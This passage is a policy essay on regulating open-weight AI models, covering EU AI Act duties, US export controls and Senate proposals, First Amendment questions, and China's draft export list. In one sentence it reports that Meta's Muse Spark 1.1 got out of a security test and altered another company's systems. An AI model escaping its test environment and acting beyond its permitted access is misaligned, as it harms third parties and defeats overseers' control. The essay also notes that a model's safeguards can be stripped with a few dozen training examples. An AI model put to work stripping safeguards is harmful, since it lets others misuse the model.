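Under the Commission's guidelines, a law firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own contracts becomes the provider of the changed model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

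Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens. The firm's 7,000 contracts come to about 50 million tokens, and it trains on them three times, for a total of 150 million. Each token takes about the same amount of computing in both cases, so the firm has used one hundred-thousandth of the original amount. It would have to do about 33,000 times as much training to become a provider, and even then its duties would cover only its own changes.

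The firm still has some duties as a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. These depend on what it does with the system:

- Drafting contracts for its own lawyers to check brings almost no duties.
- If the firm puts the assistant on its website to answer clients, it has to make clear that they are talking to a machine.
- If the firm turns the model into a tool for ranking job applicants, it becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system, with duties such as risk management and detailed documentation. A firm that buys a finished tool of this kind has lighter duties, including human oversight and keeping logs for at least six months.

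The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so the firm doesn't have to meet them yet. Someone who runs the same model at home for purely personal purposes has no duties as a deployer.

These rules seem fair to the law firm, but they also spare people who remove a model's safeguards. Removing them takes a few dozen training examples, far fewer than the 7,000 contracts, so whoever does it doesn't become the model's provider. A hub that only stores the altered model doesn't either. Other laws may punish what people later do with that model, but the duty to reduce its risks stays with the original developer, who can no longer change that copy.

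### American rules, past and pending

The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2024 the NTIA recommended monitoring open weights without restricting them. But *Geopolitical considerations*, a chapter of its report, warns that rival countries can learn from open models how to design and train their own, which could undercut American controls on chips. Developers had already used Llama 2's design to build models about as good as Llama 2.

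In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control some model weights directly. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* describes a rule that covered advanced chips and certain closed models. It applied to developers that wanted to send their weights abroad, for example to a foreign data centre. Gomes notes that it left out any model whose weights were already public. According to Just Security, one reason was the backlash against a Californian bill, vetoed by the state's governor, that would have covered open models. The Trump administration rescinded the federal rule in May 2025.

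Open-weight models are apparently exempt again in the voluntary safety review that the Trump administration has since set up. The government has published little about the review, so this is based on reports. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association. He also doubts that the review is really voluntary, since a company that refuses to take part may fear export controls.

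MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the review to cover open models. He cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no sense in testing that version less carefully. His argument is persuasive because testing can show officials what a model is able to do, even if users later strip out its refusals. Officials need to know this most when the developer can't take the model back.

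MacCarthy's plan for enforcement is less convincing. He wants the government to ban models that fail the review, and argues that criminals would struggle to get them because American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. The largest models need a host, so a ban would keep many people from using them, but smaller ones would spread as the banned image models did. He recognises that foreign servers are a problem and proposes cooperation with China, which he thinks would be easier if foreign models had to pass an American review before being sold in the United States.

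Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, probably including California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in Congress on 1 September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). It wouldn't block anything. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* calls the different treatment a double standard. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, but it has a point. Nvidia's Nemotron, an American open-weight model, had the worst result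 in the Gray Swan tests of how easily attackers could manipulate a model. Warnings about every risky model, wherever it came from, would be more useful to a shop manager choosing one to run at home.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. But Anthropic wasn't sending the models anywhere. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) asks what legal basis the government had for treating access as an export.

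American export regulations mainly cover sending goods, software or technology out of the country, and releasing technology or source code to foreigners inside it. When someone in Berlin asks Fable 5 a question, they get an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Commerce Department said that supplying computing power over the internet was not in itself an export.

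On the other side, an answer can contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted part. A foreign spy service with unlimited access to a hacking model also gets most of what it would get from the weights, so a rule that covers only the weights misses much of the danger. Anthropic obeyed the order, which left the question open.

If giving someone access to a controlled model counts as an export, any company that hosts one has to know its users' nationalities. Everyone might then have to show a passport to use the model, even for routine tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

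### Why published weights escape export controls

American export controls generally don't apply to unclassified software or technology that its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without limits on sharing it further. Requiring a licence to send a foreigner something they can download would make little sense, and scientists could hardly publish their work if every article counted as an export.

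Under the 2025 rule, a developer might have needed a licence to send an AI model's weights to one customer in Brazil but, oddly, could have avoided the rule by publishing them. This exemption works well for weights that are already public, but badly before publication, when a licence could still make a difference.

The government can make exceptions, as it does for certain computer files for making guns, which it controls even when someone has posted them online. A similar exception for the weights of dangerous models would bind American developers before they published. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The most promising is probably the supply of chips and computing power, because the largest models need so much of both.

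### Whether weights are speech

A law that requires a licence to publish something in the United States must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without a licence. It held that source code could be speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, though the court later withdrew the opinion to hear the case again. In a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs, another appeals court agreed that code was speech but gave it less protection because code also makes a machine do something.

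Model weights seem to have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because nobody writes them line by line and people can't read them to learn an idea as they can with a program. But someone who publishes weights may still be taking part in research, and other researchers study them to learn how models work. Americans also have some right to receive foreign publications, so a ban on downloading Chinese weights could face a legal challenge even though the developers are abroad.

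Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. Officials must decide quickly, a court must promptly review any refusal, and the government must prove that the ban is justified. These rules would be useful even if no judge required them. With a right to a prompt hearing, Anthropic could have demanded the government's reasons in June.

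### China's draft export controls

China, by contrast, has proposed tighter export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists AI that generates malicious code for attacks on critical infrastructure among the proposed bans. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

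According to ChinaTalk, large models would also need a licence if they met any one of three threshold tests, and the licence would cover a model's weights and private material such as source code and training methods.

| Test | What it measures | Chinese models over it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more | Computing used in training | None; the largest had used about a fifth of that |
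| 2 trillion parameters or more | Size | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| Among the world's top ten | Performance, usage, safety, training efficiency and other qualities | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking |

Accounts of the draft differ on which models these tests apply to. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, treats training on important data as a separate ground for control, as ChinaTalk does. Under that reading, the draft would cover many more models.

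Developers could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to plan for, since a model might be in the top ten on one list and absent from another. Neither the size test nor the computing test would cover the models that people run at home, which are far too small.

The ministry also left most of the ways non-specialists use AI out of its proposed export restrictions. It told reporters that the restrictions exclude access through APIs, apps, websites and online software, as well as lightweight versions that run on the user's own device, according to answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports the exclusion for APIs. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that owned those servers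 could get a licence automatically.

The draft is also lenient on open releases. It doesn't cover technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing, issued almost as soon as the developer files. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Even if everyone gets a licence, the government would learn about each release in advance and could later start refusing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the flow of open models, even though it isn't doing so now. The exclusion of online services fits this reading, because the Chinese government can still press Moonshot, for example, to cut off foreigners who use Kimi through the company's own service.

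### What followed the consultation

Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) defended the draft as a routine revision and said most AI technology would remain free to export. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still described them as a proposal. None of the sources cited here reports a final list.

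One part has been in force since 16 October. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing weights to someone abroad as an example of an export that must be registered. Registration doesn't require the ministry's permission, and it doesn't seem to have stopped releases. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* reports a claim by a Chinese state-media outlet that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week. The outlet had a strong incentive to make the system look easy, but the claim is easy to check by seeing whether the weights are public.

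Developers have still become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. If the other large developers did the same, the best open-weight models would fall further behind the closed ones, and defenders would have more time to prepare.

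The draft may not be the cause. Moonshot had probably done most of the work on Kimi K3.1 Pro before the draft appeared, because it published the model's weights less than three weeks later. Chinese developers also had earlier warning. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites a report that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July to discuss curbs on overseas access, possibly including a ban on public release (CNAS, 2026). Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model private, because anyone who wants it then has to pay.

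Beijing also has reasons to keep models open. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* explains that open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for the chips that Chinese companies can't buy. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* argues that the government is unlikely to close models for fear of dissidents, because officials already tightly control the Chinese internet. The October draft suggests that officials worry more about hacking.

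### Countries that build on Chinese models

Beijing's draft rule, if made final, would affect people who had no say in it. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open models and considers what it could mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms.

Many governments have based their plans on downloadable models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their model, 19 started from an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and four did both. So more than half of the 40 depend at least partly on somebody else's weights, though these figures don't show how many of the models are built on Chinese ones.

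A ministry that built its national assistant on a Qwen model could keep using that model but might not get the next version. Lawfare compares this to Ethiopia's dependence on Chinese telecoms equipment. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover its bargaining position. Downloaded weights create a weaker dependence because they need no spare parts. The ministry's main problem would be that its assistant fell steadily behind what people could use elsewhere.

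Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that Indian businesses also can't be sure of future releases or of the terms for commercial use. They could switch to the Chinese developers' online services, which the draft rules don't cover, but many of them chose open weights to avoid depending on a hosted service.

### Licences, a safe harbour and chips

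Proposals for American law differ mainly in the stage at which they would apply. A licensing system for weights would apply just before a developer publishes them, the last point at which refusing permission can still work. It could exempt small models and require tests only for the most capable ones. But it would bind only developers within reach of American law, so a Chinese developer could still publish an equivalent model.

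Banning the foreign models as well is a cruder answer. Just Security describes a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would prohibit trade with China in AI models, including open ones. Universities and companies would obey such a law, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal who already plans to break into a hospital's computers.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American developers the antitrust safe harbour they want, which would protect them from being sued for working together against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once independent evaluators had judged the risks. The think tank argues that customers now choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global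 AI Safety*, also wants safer American open models to be a national priority.

The Manhattan Institute's plan for American releases is hard to time because the best Chinese open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the closed frontier. An American model released a year behind the frontier would be safer to publish, but few people would choose it over a better Chinese model. One released three months behind could compete, but would leave defenders only three months to prepare. The institute concedes that the range of models both strong enough and safe enough is narrow. Its plan makes most sense where an equally capable Chinese model is already public, since the American one then adds little risk and may have better safeguards for people who keep the default settings.

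Controls on computing power act earliest. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* argues that Washington should leave open weights alone and press its advantage in chipmaking, because Huawei can produce only a fraction as many advanced chips. Many companies also favor leaving open weights alone. An industry letter from July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, defends open release while admitting that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them.

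Chip controls could delay the next large model but, like licences, they have to be in place before the capability they are meant to restrict exists. Rules for employers and other users can still work after that.

| Rule or proposal | Point of control | Does it cover open-weight models? | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of model providers | The developer | Yes; open-source models have fewer duties, unless they pose systemic risk | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
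| EU AI Act, duties of deployers | The organisation using the tool | Yes, the same as closed ones | Partly in force; high-risk duties postponed |
| NTIA recommendation (2024) | None; the government would monitor | Yes, but without restricting them | Advice |
| US control on exporting weights (2025) | The developer sending weights abroad | No | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| US federal safety review | The developer, before release | Reportedly not | Voluntary |
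| Senate draft | The developer | Unclear; blocking would work only before publication | Draft |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | None; it would promote some models and warn about others | Yes | Bill before Congress |
| US rule on rented chips | Chip suppliers and data centres | Only indirectly, by slowing future models | In force since November 2026 |
| Chinese registration duty | The exporter | Yes, at least when a company licenses listed weights abroad | In force since October 2026 |
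| Chinese draft export list | The exporter | Yes, above the thresholds, with automatic licences for open-sourcing; weights already public are exempt | Proposal |
| Licensing of weights | The developer, before publication | Yes | Proposal; may conflict with the First Amendment |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Developers that want the protection | Yes; it would require open releases | Think-tank proposal |
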